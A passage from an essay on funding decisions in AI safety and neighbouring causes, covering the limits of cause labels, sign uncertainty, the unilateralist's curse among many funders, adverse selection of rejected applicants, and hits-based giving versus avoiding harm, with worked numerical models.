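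Another reader objected that the scheme depends on how finely one divides causes. Animal welfare could be one cause or two, farmed animals and wild animals, and the division could continue until each "cause" was a single intervention. Rethink Priorities accepted that the distinction disappears if the division goes that far, but replied that comparing only farmed animals with wild ones still doesn't show how either compares with preventing pandemics.

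The objection is useful to a funder because it treats how informative a label is as a matter of degree. The variance in project value (the square of the standard deviation) is the sum of the variance between label averages and the variance among projects that share a label. For a funder who knows only the average for each label, reading the label is like vetting with an accuracy equal to the square root of the share of variance that lies between labels. That accuracy is 0.32 if labels account for 10% of the variance and 0.71 if they account for half.

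Narrower labels raise that share. A funder learns much more about a project from the label "audits of how companies store their model weights" than from "AI safety". But the funder also has to know the average for each label, and narrower labels have fewer past projects to learn it from. A label that covered a single project would be perfectly accurate, but the funder would have to vet the project to find the label's average.

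### Goals that might do harm

Even the narrower labels in AI safety can leave open whether a project helps or harms. Luke Muehlhauser explains this problem from a funder's point of view in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in the winter of 2020–21. AI governance covers the laws, norms and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. People in the field generally pursue an intermediate goal, such as a new regulation, in the hope that it will make the arrival of very powerful AI go better.

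Muehlhauser often couldn't tell whether achieving a goal would help. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might make politics less zero-sum by speeding up economic growth, or it might leave too little time to prepare. He calls this sign uncertainty, and says it often lowers a goal's expected value so much that Open Philanthropy does not prioritise it.

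He gives the example of a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of producing almost nothing. Its expected value is 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. Now suppose the grant has the same 40% chance of achieving its goal, but the funder is only 70% sure that the goal is good and thinks that achieving a bad goal would do 100 units of harm. The expected value falls to 0.4 × (70 − 30), or 16 units, and each unit now costs $62,500. If the funder is only 50% sure, the expected value is zero, however likely the grantee is to succeed.

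Open Philanthropy responded by favouring research into which goals are worth pursuing, training for people entering the field, and better advice for governments. It also backed a few goals it had come to believe in, such as better methods for ensuring that advanced AI systems behave as intended. Muehlhauser had no settled list of such goals because his expectations were still changing. He made the same point about intermediate goals in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*.

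This response is sensible but only partly avoids the problem. Research on which goals are good can still mislead people, and those who enter the field will eventually have to pursue goals of their own. Muehlhauser acknowledged that there was usually some doubt about whether even the work he thought had helped had done more good than harm. If a specialist in AI governance couldn't confidently say whether the field's main goals would do more good than harm, a donor can't tell from the label "AI governance".

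### Labels are cheap

An applicant can adopt a label with almost no effort. A team that studies how to make chatbots more reliable can describe its work as product research to an investor and as AI safety to a foundation, and both descriptions may be honest. When funders give money to projects with a certain label, more teams have a reason to use it.

New funding can lower the average value of projects under a cause label by attracting worse ones. Suppose a hundred AI safety projects are worth 1 unit on average, and a large new fund for AI safety attracts another fifty that average −0.5. The average across all 150 falls to 0.5, although none of the original projects has got worse. A donor relying on the earlier average would overestimate the current one by a factor of two.

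A grant in a neighbouring field shows how little a cause label tells outsiders. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 to Helena, an organisation with both a charity and an investment arm. Open Philanthropy's *Helena Health Security Policy* explains the grant in two sentences, which give the amount and say that the money supports policy work on health security, within the funder's focus area of biosecurity and pandemic preparedness.

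In 2023 a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that nothing in public view supported the grant beyond that focus area. The critic could find no record of work on health security policy at Helena and asked why it was a better choice than established organisations in the field. (The critic disclosed having once applied unsuccessfully for a job at Open Philanthropy.)

The head of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme, who had investigated the grant, replied that he had called references about Helena's claims and considered similar concerns. He said he had decided the case was strong enough to bet on a large success, at a time when the funding bar was lower. He also said that his contact with Helena was limited to three phone calls and some emails, and that there was no conflict of interest. Some readers found this reassuring. Others said that even a long shot needs a specific reason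 to think it might succeed, and that he hadn't given one.

About six months later another reader, who had no part in the grant, wrote that Helena's recent work fully justified it. According to Helena, a meeting at Bellagio led to a statement on biosecurity in the age of AI, which called for governments and companies to set up joint task forces immediately. The statement is evidence that Helena could do serious work in the field, but it leaves open whether the task forces would reduce the danger, which is the kind of question that troubled Muehlhauser.

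Open Philanthropy did vet the grant, if briefly, and did not fund it on its label alone. But the label was nearly all that anyone else could see. A second donor who copied the grant would have been relying either on the "biosecurity" label or on an Open Philanthropy investigation whose reasoning was private.

### Trying to find the sign of a whole class

A funder would have a much better reason to fund by label if it could establish that a whole class of grants does good on balance. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), Matt Clancy, then a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, attempts this for spending on science. He asks whether the benefits of faster science outweigh the danger that it will help people engineer deadly viruses.

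His model compares the world as it is with one in which science pauses for a year. The pause leaves people permanently a little poorer and less healthy than they would have been. It also delays by a year the start of what he calls the time of perils, when advances in biology raise the annual risk of a catastrophe. He bases his estimate of that risk on a forecasting tournament with 170 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and the rest were experts in the relevant subjects.

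If engineered pandemics can kill many people but can't end civilisation, science does more harm than good only when the new dangers raise annual mortality by more than about 0.13 to 0.15 percentage points. Both groups' forecasts imply a much smaller increase. On Clancy's preferred assumptions, a dollar spent on science does 60 to 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year.

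The possibility of extinction makes it uncertain whether faster science does good or harm. The experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk of about 0.023% during the time of perils, while the superforecasters' imply about 0.00016%, roughly 140 times lower. The expected loss is this risk multiplied by the value of the future that extinction would destroy. Faster science therefore does harm if the long-run future is worth more than 100 to 500 years of the world's present welfare on the experts' figure, or more than 20,000 to 100,000 years on the superforecasters'.

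Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, partly because participants who best predicted other people's forecasts tended to expect less risk. He also suspects that the experts are pessimistic in general. Participants who worried most about AI put the chance of a natural catastrophe, such as an asteroid impact, more than ten times as high as those who worried least, although the two dangers are largely unrelated.

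He gives the experts a one in four chance of being right. If they are, he sees an even chance that the dangerous discoveries are still to come and, if so, an even chance that faster science wouldn't also speed up the defences. Multiplying 0.25 by 0.5 by 0.5 gives about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk.

An action with a 94% chance of doing good still has a negative expected value if the loss in the bad case is more than about 16 times the gain in the good case. Clancy recognises this but declines to finish the calculation, because he distrusts models that reach so far beyond historical experience. He recommends treating faster science and lower risk as separate goals and funding both, usually without worrying about how one affects the other. He makes an exception where the danger is unusually clear, as in gain-of-function research, which can make a virus more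 dangerous in order to study it.

Even Clancy's careful analysis therefore depends on how much we value the long-run future and which forecasters we believe. A funder must still check which science grants involve gain-of-function research. AI safety is harder to judge because it lacks the long record of gains in health and income that Clancy could weigh against the forecasts of harm.

### When funding by label makes sense

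Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and his colleagues collected data on interventions in health, education, American social policy and climate policy. The best measurable interventions were about ten times as effective as the mean, less than some effective altruists had supposed. Todd guesses that choosing carefully within a field multiplies a person's impact by about ten, with a range of 3 to 100, and that choosing the field carefully can multiply it by significantly more.

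One critic replied that Todd's data mostly cover direct services, whereas a large funder can also pay for advocacy or new technology, where results vary far more. The critic added that the huge differences between causes come from much more speculative estimates. Todd agreed that research and advocacy were missing from the data, and that one should shrink the estimated differences between causes more than those between solutions. He had tried to allow for this. He also thought that in most fields, and especially in advocacy, the chance of picking something harmful is above 1%.

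Even if Todd is right about the size of the differences between causes, vetting could still be very valuable. Suppose a donor moves from a cause where the average project is worth 1 unit to one where it is worth 20, gaining 19 units per project without any vetting. If the second cause is better only because its problem is twenty times as important, the standard deviation also grows twentyfold, from 3 in the earlier example to 60, and perfect vetting would add another 15 units per project. But if the second cause is better because its projects reliably work, and the standard deviation is still 3, vetting would add almost nothing.

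The case for funding projects just because they are labelled AI safety is strongest for people who believe disaster is likely by default. Some of them argue that when things are going badly, there must be more ways to improve matters than to make them worse, so funders should support a wide range of projects. With few evaluators and little time, waiting to vet each project could do more harm than occasionally funding a bad one. Others reply that current work on safety standards is going well, and that loud campaigns by people who don't know the background could undermine it. The disagreement is partly about how much worse a harmful project could make things.

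A funder can reasonably rely on a cause label if four conditions hold. First, there is evidence, apart from the importance of the problem, that the average project under the label is worth much more than the next best use of the money. Second, the projects don't vary much around that average. Third, the damage any one project could do is small or easy to reverse. Fourth, it is hard for outsiders to claim the label. Stipends for students at an established research programme come fairly close to meeting these conditions, because somebody has already selected the students and a weak one mostly wastes a year's stipend.

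The label "AI policy" is a poor guide to a project's value, because projects under it differ greatly and anyone can use the name. A mistaken law may also last for decades. A funder therefore needs to know at least which law a project is trying to pass and why that law would help.

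## What happens when many funders decide independently

A funder can know exactly which law a project promotes and still misjudge whether that law would help. When several funders consider the same project, each may misjudge it in a different way, and the project often needs money from only one of them.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) called this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When many well-meaning people can each take an action on their own judgment, harmful actions happen too often. One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have introduced them, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, to decide in 1859 that a few rabbits would do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

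### How the risk grows with the number of funders

In the model, N funders consider a project whose true value is V. Each sees V plus a random error of its own, and funds the project if the result is above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is smaller than x. A funder turns the project down if its error is smaller than −V, which has probability F(−V). Because the errors are independent, all N funders turn it down with probability F(−V)^N, so

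Probability that somebody funds the project = 1 − F(−V)^N

If a harmful project has V = −1 and funders' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, then F(1) is 0.84 and a single funder backs the project about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one funder backs it is 50% with four funders, 58% with five and 82% with ten. This happens even though no funder in the model is selfish or biased towards saying yes. The average of ten independent estimates would probably be close to the truth, but the project gets funded if the highest estimate is positive, and that estimate is probably too high.

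Worse projects are easier to spot. At V = −2, a single funder mistakenly funds the project only 2% of the time, and at least one of ten funders does so 21% of the time. But if the project is so unusual that the errors in funders' estimates are twice as large, the figure for ten funders goes back up to 82%.

Extra funders also make good projects more likely to be funded. A single funder wrongly refuses a project worth +1 about 16% of the time, while the chance that ten independent funders all refuse it is about one in a hundred million. Whether extra funders do more good overall therefore depends on the mix of projects. If every project is worth either +1 or −1, ten independent funders do better than one only if more than about 81% of the projects are good.

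### Ways to lift the curse

The simplest remedy is for funders to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. Bostrom and colleagues point out that this isn't always possible. Funders may not know who else is considering the project, and sometimes the information they would need to share is dangerous. Funders can also know the same facts and still disagree.

Better vetting helps even if funders never speak to each other. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigning for AI systems that might deserve moral consideration, describes ten hypothetical organisations that each judge a harmful plan correctly 90% of the time. The chance that all ten judge it correctly is 35%. If criticism from colleagues and outsiders cut each organisation's error rate from 10% to 3%, that chance would rise to 74%.

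A funder that can't consult anyone can still discount its own estimate. Its decision to fund makes a difference only if everyone else refuses, so it should estimate the project's value assuming they have. Careful bidders at auctions similarly bid less than they think an item is worth, because they know the winner is usually whoever overestimated it most.

Bostrom and colleagues calculated how cautious funders should be if true values and errors both follow bell curves with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. Two funders should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four funders only if theirs is above about 1. Shrinking estimates towards the average corrects for the optimizer's curse but would not help here, because shrinking a positive estimate towards zero never makes it negative.

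On the same assumptions, the average gain per project considered is:

| Rule | One funder | Four funders | Ten funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts on any estimate above zero | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Each acts only above the best shared threshold | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| All pool their estimates and decide together | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

Funders who knew every project's true value would get 0.40. So having many funders is bad if each takes its own estimate at face value, but better than having one if they are suitably cautious. For example, with four funders, raising the threshold to 1 cuts the chance that somebody funds the −1 project from 50% to 9%, while a +1 project still has a 94% chance of being funded.

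To do the calculation, each funder must know roughly how many others there are and how wrong they tend to be, and that they are all using the same threshold. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually manage this, so they also suggest deferring to a group rule, with the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest person decide, cuts the chance that a group of five takes the −1 action from 58% to 16%. A majority vote cuts it to 3%. If no vote is possible, each member can imagine one and act only if the majority would probably approve.

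American microbiologists used such a rule in 1974, when a large group of them agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which is made by combining genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced broad agreement on guidelines.

Deciding who should vote can be hard. If only the people able to take the action have a vote, the result may be too favourable, because some people who thought the action was a bad idea never acquired the means to take it. A vote among AI safety funders would similarly leave out donors who stayed away because they thought the field did harm. It can also be hard to decide whether to count the vote of someone who intends to go ahead whatever the result.

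### When any funder can block a project

The curse also works in reverse when a project needs everyone's approval, because the most pessimistic person then decides. For example, any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. Some vetoes reflect national interests, but others may come from honest disagreement about what would help. In the model, a +1 project that needs approval from all five funders is rejected 58% of the time.

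*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), an economic analysis of how organisations choose projects, describes the general trade-off. Requiring more agreement within a committee means accepting fewer bad projects but rejecting more good ones. With five funders and the same errors as before, the numbers are:

| Approvals required | Chance that a −1 project goes ahead | Chance that a +1 project goes ahead |
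|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 58% | over 99.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 18% | 99.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 3% | 97% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.3% | 82% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.01% | 42% |

Requiring a second opinion provides most of the benefit. It cuts the risk from the harmful project by more than two thirds and almost never stops the good one. But the protection weakens as the group grows. If approval from any two of ten funders is enough, the harmful project goes ahead 49% of the time. The essay on digital minds also warns about this case, in which a few optimists act together against the judgment of almost everyone else.

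A single dominant funder avoids the curse because no second funder can make a different mistake. In the model, it backs the −1 project 16% of the time. It also refuses the +1 project 16% of the time, and the applicant then has no other funder to ask. If smaller funders remain but won't support anything the dominant funder has refused, they in effect give it a veto. A good project then needs approval from two funders, and gets it only 71% of the time.

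EA Funds lets donors pool their money and leave the choice of grants to expert managers. In the discussion under *Update on Effective Altruism Funds* (2017), someone who raised money for projects said that applying in one place was convenient, but that if the managers made a mistake there were "no other donors to appeal to anymore". Another person replied that centralisation helps prevent the unilateralist's curse but risks making the funds a single point of failure.

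Several readers suggested vetoes. One proposed that each fund have several managers with different outlooks, each able to veto three grants a year. The limit is sensible because it saves vetoes for grants that a manager thinks would be terrible. Other readers objected that a veto does nothing for good projects that managers overlook, and that vetoes have their own version of the unilateralist's curse, in which one mistaken manager can block a good project. Allowing vetoes only against projects that funders think are harmful, not ones they find unimpressive, would avoid some of these mistakes, since a useless project doesn't need stopping in the same way.

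### Would rational funders avoid the curse?

Bostrom and colleagues assume that each person acts on their own impression. One objection is that rational people wouldn't do this. It draws on Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's 1998 analysis of jury voting.

Suppose half of all projects are good and half are harmful, and each of 15 funders independently forms a favourable or unfavourable impression of a project, with a 75% chance of being right. A funder with a favourable impression realises that its choice matters only if the other 14 decline to fund the project. If they decline because their impressions were unfavourable, the odds that the project is harmful are 3^13 to 1, or about 1.6 million to 1, even after counting the funder's own favourable impression, so it should decline too.

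But the other funders can reason in the same way. If they would all hold back regardless of what they thought of the project, their inaction is no evidence of its quality, so the funder should go back to trusting its own impression, and the argument starts again.

The circle ends only if funders with favourable impressions sometimes make a grant and sometimes don't. With these numbers, each should make a grant about 15% of the time, and at that rate no funder could improve the result by changing its own behaviour. Somebody then funds a harmful project 43% of the time, compared with 99% when every favourable impression leads to a grant. However, a good project goes unfunded 18% of the time.

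Overall, a group of rational funders makes the wrong decision about 30% of the time, compared with 49% if everyone acts on their impressions. A single funder deciding for the whole group would be wrong only 25% of the time, and a majority vote only 2% of the time. The rational funders do badly partly because they can't tell a strong impression from a weak one. In the version with numerical estimates, they can fund only the projects they feel most strongly about.

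The objection is right that the curse isn't inevitable, but it is much less clear that funders avoid it in practice. Few would roll dice to decide whether to support a project they liked. The digital minds essay cites experimental evidence that people from many professions reason in ways that expose them to the curse.

### Does the model fit grants?

One commenter on the EA Funds update argued that the unilateralist's curse does not apply to donations, because a funder can give a little or a lot, while a scientist can only publish a secret or not. On this view, when several people can usefully give to the same project, they are as likely to give too little in total as too much.

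The commenter is right about projects whose effects grow in proportion to their budgets. Suppose each of ten funders gives a project $10,000 if it estimates that the project's value is positive. With the same 16% error rate, a harmful project raises an average of $16,000 out of a possible $100,000. With a hundred funders, it raises an average of $160,000 out of a possible $1 million. The proportion is the same, so having more independent funders does not bias the total towards harmful projects.

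But if $10,000 is enough to publish a method for defeating a safeguard, the first grant can do all the damage, and the chance that at least one funder makes it is 82%. The curse applies most strongly to projects that one funder can easily afford, that need no renewal, and whose results nobody can undo. It applies much less to a research institute that must persuade several funders every year, because most of them would have to make the same mistake.

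A grant too small to fund a project on its own can still start it if it leads to others. The EA Funds update describes an early case, in which the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a new organisation that offered practical support to researchers, asked the Long-Term Future Fund for $50,000. The fund gave all it had, $14,838.02, and two other sources provided the rest. Nick Beckstead, who managed the fund, saw himself as a natural first funder for such projects. He had not checked much whether anyone else would have funded this one, and he trusted other likely supporters to choose wisely. If those supporters had trusted him in the same way, the organisation could have raised its whole budget on one person's judgment.

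A single funder can also do too much of something that comes in degrees. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) studies plans to cool the planet by putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. This would be so cheap that one determined country with a medium-sized economy could do it alone, to the detriment of others. Something similar happens if each funder tops up a project to the size it prefers. If nine funders think a campaign should get nothing and a tenth thinks it should get $500,000, it gets $500,000, because the others can't make negative grants. Weitzman proposes requiring more than a simple majority for any increase. In his model, this gives the best result for the group as a whole, though he calls the work exploratory.

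The model also assumes that funders make independent mistakes. In a small field, they often read the same reports, call the same referees and ask each other for advice. If half the variance in their errors is shared, the chance that at least one of ten funders backs the −1 project falls from 82% to about 54%. If they share all their errors, it falls to 16%, the same as for a single funder.

When funders share an error, nobody corrects it. If the field as a whole overrates a certain kind of project, funders will confidently approve it by majority vote. If ten funders all rely on the same respected adviser, their agreement is weak evidence because it reflects only one opinion.

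*The Winner's Curse in Banking* (Shaffer, 1997) calculates how much it can matter whether lenders share a judgment or judge independently when rejected applicants keep trying. If a town has 20 banks, and each independently identifies good and bad borrowers correctly 90% of the time, a bad borrower who tries every bank has an 88% chance of getting a loan. The banks would lose the same proportion of their lending if they all used one credit score that was right only 53% of the time.

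But that credit score would also turn away nearly half of the good borrowers. When Shaffer compared profits instead of losses, the answer depended on the stakes. In an example with more good borrowers and less costly bad ones, banks earned more by judging borrowers independently unless the shared score reached about 89.7% accuracy. AI safety funders who fear a few very harmful projects therefore have more reason to share their assessments than funders who mostly fear missing good ones.

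### Projects that other funders have refused

Applicants often try funders one after another and stop once they are funded. Those still applying therefore include many whom other funders have turned down, an effect economists call adverse selection.

In the earlier example, half of all projects are good and each funder is right 75% of the time. Each funder is therefore three times as likely to refuse a harmful project as a good one, so each refusal divides the odds that a project is good by three. Those odds are 1 to 1 at the first funder, 1 to 3 at the second, 1 to 9 at the third, and about 1 to 20,000 at the tenth, after nine refusals.

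Usually a funder doesn't know how many others have already said no. If there are ten funders and applicants visit them in random order until one says yes, only 26% of the applications each funder receives are for good projects. If a funder knew it was the first to see a project, a favourable impression would make it 75% sure that the project was good. When it doesn't know its place in the order, the same impression should make it only 51% sure. *Finding a Good Price in Opaque Over-the-Counter Markets* (Zhu, 2012) describes how buyers draw the same inference when a seller visits them one at a time, because a visit suggests that others may have made poor offers.

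New funders may face the worst applications. Shaffer argues that a new bank attracts the usual borrowers plus a backlog of people every existing bank has refused. In American data from 1986 to 1995, banks in their third to sixth years wrote off roughly twice as large a share of their loans as mature banks did. Inexperience could also explain this, but Shaffer doubts it is the whole explanation because regulators required new banks to have experienced staff in key positions.

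More recent evidence comes from the private risk ratings that large American banks report to the Federal Reserve. Beyhaghi, Fracassi and Weitzner (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Corporate Loan Markets*, found that companies borrowing in counties with more banks were riskier, even when they looked the same on paper. They also paid higher interest rates. Six extra banks went with an increase of 0.07 percentage points, which is small, but competition would normally lower rates. In Texas McCombs' *More Banks Mean Higher Costs for Borrowers*, Fracassi concludes that a strong small business might prefer a place with few banks, while one that has been rejected everywhere else might prefer a place with many.

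How much a refusal should count depends on the reason for it. In 2016 new capital rules led the largest banks to cut their lending, so a refusal from one of them became weaker evidence against the company that had applied. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that interest rates and estimated risk then fell where those banks had been most active. Likewise, a funder should worry much less about a project that an earlier funder refused because it had run out of money than about one it refused because it thought the project dangerous. The odds of 1 to 20,000 would make sense only if all nine funders had refused on the merits and judged the project independently.

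*The (Mis)use of Information in Decentralised Markets* (Akkar, 2025) shows that markets don't always do better with more buyers or better-informed ones. In its model, a seller visits buyers in random order, and no buyer knows how many have already refused. Adding buyers eventually helps only if evidence in an asset's favour can be arbitrarily strong. Otherwise, the extra refusals eventually outweigh anything a buyer can learn, and the market does no better than if nobody had any information.

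Akkar also finds that the value of extra information depends on which decision it changes. The market works better when evidence leads a buyer to turn down something she would have accepted, but worse when it leads her to accept something she would have rejected, unless she would be right to buy even if every other buyer had refused. Funders differ from Akkar's buyers in caring about the common good, but the result suggests that it is safer for a funder to take a second look at projects it is about to approve than at those it is about to reject, and that it should reverse a rejection only if the project would still seem good after every other funder had refused it.

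As a precaution, funders can ask applicants who has turned them down and why. But one funder's mistake could then persuade all the others, and a good project would lose the second chance that independent funders were supposed to give it. Funders can reduce this risk by writing down their own estimate of a project before they hear anyone else's.

### The case for acting alone

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people worry too much about unilateral action and too little about conformity. Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler all acted without their societies' approval. People already have many reasons not to act alone, including loyalty, fear of punishment, and the difficulty of raising money or having a better idea. A general rule in favour of conformity would add another. If an action is dangerous, its opponents should explain the specific harm rather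 than appeal to the curse.

Bostrom and colleagues accept much of the history. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. They reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones. They also say that even if the curse did good overall in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority, it could still do harm now. Science today rewards originality, so it may have less deference to offset.

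One reader of the essay replied that Galileo and the Church had different goals, as did Ellsberg and many of the officials who stayed silent. The curse concerns people who share a goal and disagree only about how to reach it. AI safety funders are closer to that situation, so they have less reason to dismiss each other's refusals as self-interest. Another reader pointed out that modern technology makes more mistakes permanent, so a good historical record for acting alone is less reassuring than it looks.

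The essay's strongest point is that acting alone often does little harm. According to the essay on digital minds, independent action can likewise be beneficial when mistakes are minor and easy to reverse, or when the person acting bears the downsides and everyone shares the benefits. A commenter on *Issues with centralised grantmaking* similarly expected the risk to vary with the cause and the type of project. It is good for one enthusiastic funder to support unfashionable theoretical work that nobody else will fund, since a mistake would probably waste only a salary. But the same funder should want at least one other to agree before funding a campaign that could turn legislators against a whole field.

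Funders can require agreement before funding a project and still judge it independently, or, as one reader advised, "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". Majority votes work well in the models because the voters make different mistakes, and people who feel pressure to conform will start making the same ones.

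## Seeking rare large successes or avoiding harm

Requiring a second funder to agree blocks few good projects if those projects look good to most funders. Some philanthropists believe that the very best projects look strange or hopeless at first, so the requirement would screen them out. They practise hits-based giving, accepting many failed grants for the sake of a few very large successes.

Holden Karnofsky argued for seeking rare large successes in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, where he and Cari Tuna had to approve each grant. The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, has published an updated version of the argument as *Hits-Based Giving*.

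### The case for hits

Both versions compare two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and would otherwise achieve nothing. Each would prevent 500 deaths in expectation, so Karnofsky considers them equally promising. He would fund work that is more than 90% likely to fail if the possible success were large enough.

That comparison doesn't favour risky grants over safe ones. Karnofsky expects many of the best grants to be risky because other funders neglect risky projects. Those funders probably already support ideas with strong evidence and wide appeal. Companies need profits and governments answer to voters, while a philanthropist can back an unpopular idea for decades.

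He also cites historical examples. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving over a billion lives. The philanthropist Katharine McCormick was the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors spent heavily to change the American legal profession, though they could not know whether they would succeed. One success on this scale could make up for many failures.

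Famous successes are a biased sample, because people rarely write histories of grants that achieved nothing. Karnofsky accepts that this bias is possible but says he was not choosing from a huge field, since each donor would probably have been on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists interested in the issue even before making the gift. This only partly answers the objection, because each donor may also have funded many projects that are now forgotten.

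Karnofsky adds that his examples show how large an effect philanthropy can have, not whether the effect was good. Whether the conservative legal campaign did good or harm depends on one's politics. Coefficient Giving now uses a less divisive example, the March of Dimes charity's support for Jonas Salk's polio vaccine. But if a few donors with unusual ideas can have effects this large, some of those effects could be harmful.

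Coefficient Giving doesn't require consensus, because it thinks compromise between many perspectives produces defensible decisions but filters out unusual ideas. Senior leaders must approve its grants, though they often defer to the staff who know a cause best. Karnofsky wanted individuals to pursue the ideas that excited them, and the better ideas to gain support as they proved their value. That works well if the worse ideas lose support before they do much damage.

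Coefficient Giving's version is more cautious in some ways. It suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and says that failed high-risk bets can have real downsides. It may therefore choose a lower-risk grant even when a riskier one has a higher estimated value. In 2016 Karnofsky used the worst plausible case to decide how cautiously to approach a project and how much time to spend on counterarguments. Coefficient Giving now also aims for projects whose worst case is acceptable.

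Even so, the disappointing bets it lists all achieved too little, and it gives no example of a bet that made matters worse. Its funding for gene drives, a genetic technology for fighting malaria, has advanced the science but has not yet saved lives. After COVID-19 it backed advocacy for pandemic preparedness, but most of the proposed public money never arrived.

### Where the comparison with venture capital fails

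Karnofsky compares hits-based giving to venture capital, in which investors buy shares in many young companies and make most of their profit from a few. Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of 100 companies. If 99 go bankrupt and one returns 200 times the investment, the fund doubles its money. It can't lose more than $1 million on any company, whatever damage the company does, because the law generally protects shareholders from a company's debts.

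A foundation can't lose more than the amount of a grant either, but it is trying to improve the world, and the harm a grant does to the world isn't limited to that amount. The comparison therefore holds only for the foundation's finances. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum observed that people who look for outstanding projects like to compare themselves to gold prospectors, but that nobody can find a negative amount of gold.

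Young companies can also harm outsiders, but one participant in a debate about funding charity through markets argued that companies get useful feedback. A company usually grows if its product is good and stops if it is bad, and people it harms can sue. Many AI safety projects get no such feedback. A published method for defeating a safeguard can do all its damage even if the project never grows, and the victims may never learn who funded it.

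### Two portfolios of a hundred projects

Whether a funder should mainly seek big successes or avoid harm depends on how large and how common each is. In a forum debate about adverse selection, someone who helps run a funding platform illustrated this with two portfolios of 100 projects.

In the mild portfolio, one project is worth +1,000 units, four are worth −100 each, and the other 95 are worth about zero. Funding everything yields 1,000 − 400, or +600. In the severe portfolio, two projects are worth +1,000 each, three are worth −1,000 each, and the rest are worth about zero. Funding everything yields 2,000 − 3,000, or −1,000.

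Now suppose the funder vets the projects. The vetting stops a share d of the harm but also loses a share h of the successes. In the mild portfolio it prevents 400d units of harm and gives up 1,000h units of benefit, so it is better than funding everything only if

400d > 1,000h

In the severe portfolio the condition is

3,000d > 2,000h

Vetting the mild portfolio must therefore stop harm at more than 2.5 times the rate at which it loses successes. Vetting the severe portfolio only has to stop harm at two thirds of the rate at which it loses successes. The table shows the expected totals.

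| What the funder does | Mild portfolio | Severe portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Funds everything | +600 | −1,000 |
| Stops 40% of harm, loses 20% of successes | +560 | −200 |
| Stops 60% of harm, loses 20% of successes | +640 | +400 |
| Stops 50% of harm, loses 5% of successes | +750 | +400 |
| Funds nothing | 0 | 0 |

Vetting that stops 60% of the harm and loses 20% of the successes turns the severe portfolio from a large loss into a gain. In the mild portfolio, it keeps 800 units of benefit and leaves 160 units of harm, so the net benefit is only 40 units higher than if everything were funded. The cost of vetting could easily cancel that gain.

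Vetting the severe portfolio has to do better than keeping the money, which has a value of zero. Doing better than funding everything is too low a standard, because rejecting half the projects at random would also meet it. If vetting loses 20% of the successes, it has to stop more than about 47% of the harm before the portfolio is worth funding.

The person who proposed the portfolios thought the mild one was closer to the truth, because the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm. He added that the best projects often don't look good at first. His own company had looked sketchy, and two other programmes rejected it before it won a grant. In the mild portfolio, a funder who picked only ten projects and avoided every harmful one would still need a more than 60% chance of including the single success to do better than funding everything.

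The portfolios also show what funders might lose by requiring a second opinion. In the earlier model with five funders, requiring two approvals instead of one stopped 69% of mistaken grants to a harmful project and almost never stopped a good one. But suppose each funder has a 20% chance of recognising a future hit. There is then a 67% chance that at least one of the five approves it and a 26% chance that at least two do, so requiring two approvals loses 61% of the hits that a single approval would have funded. If the two portfolios contain the projects that would go ahead with a single approval, requiring a second cuts the mild portfolio from +600 to about +266. It improves the severe one from −1,000 to about −157, which is still worse than funding nothing.

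Funders can reduce this loss by asking reviewers to agree only that a project won't do great harm, not that it will succeed. This review might stop half the harm and lose only 5% of the successes, which would improve both portfolios.

Nobody knows which portfolio better describes AI safety, and the answer probably differs between kinds of project. Abstract theoretical research seems closer to the mild portfolio, while political campaigns and work with dangerous information seem closer to the severe one. Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that the same factors enlarge both benefits and harms, which is a reason not to assume that the harms are always small.

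### What spreading grants can do

Hits-based funders need to make many grants. If 1% of projects succeed, as in the mild portfolio, a donor who makes five grants has a 95% chance of funding no successes. With 100 grants the chance is 37%, and with 300 it is 5%. A small donor can spread money across more projects by giving through a pooled fund.

If projects' results are independent, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average result of n grants has an expected value of μ and a standard deviation of σ/√n. Spreading money across more projects therefore makes the average result more predictable without changing its expected value. This is useful if the average project does good, but it makes harm more reliable if the average project is harmful.

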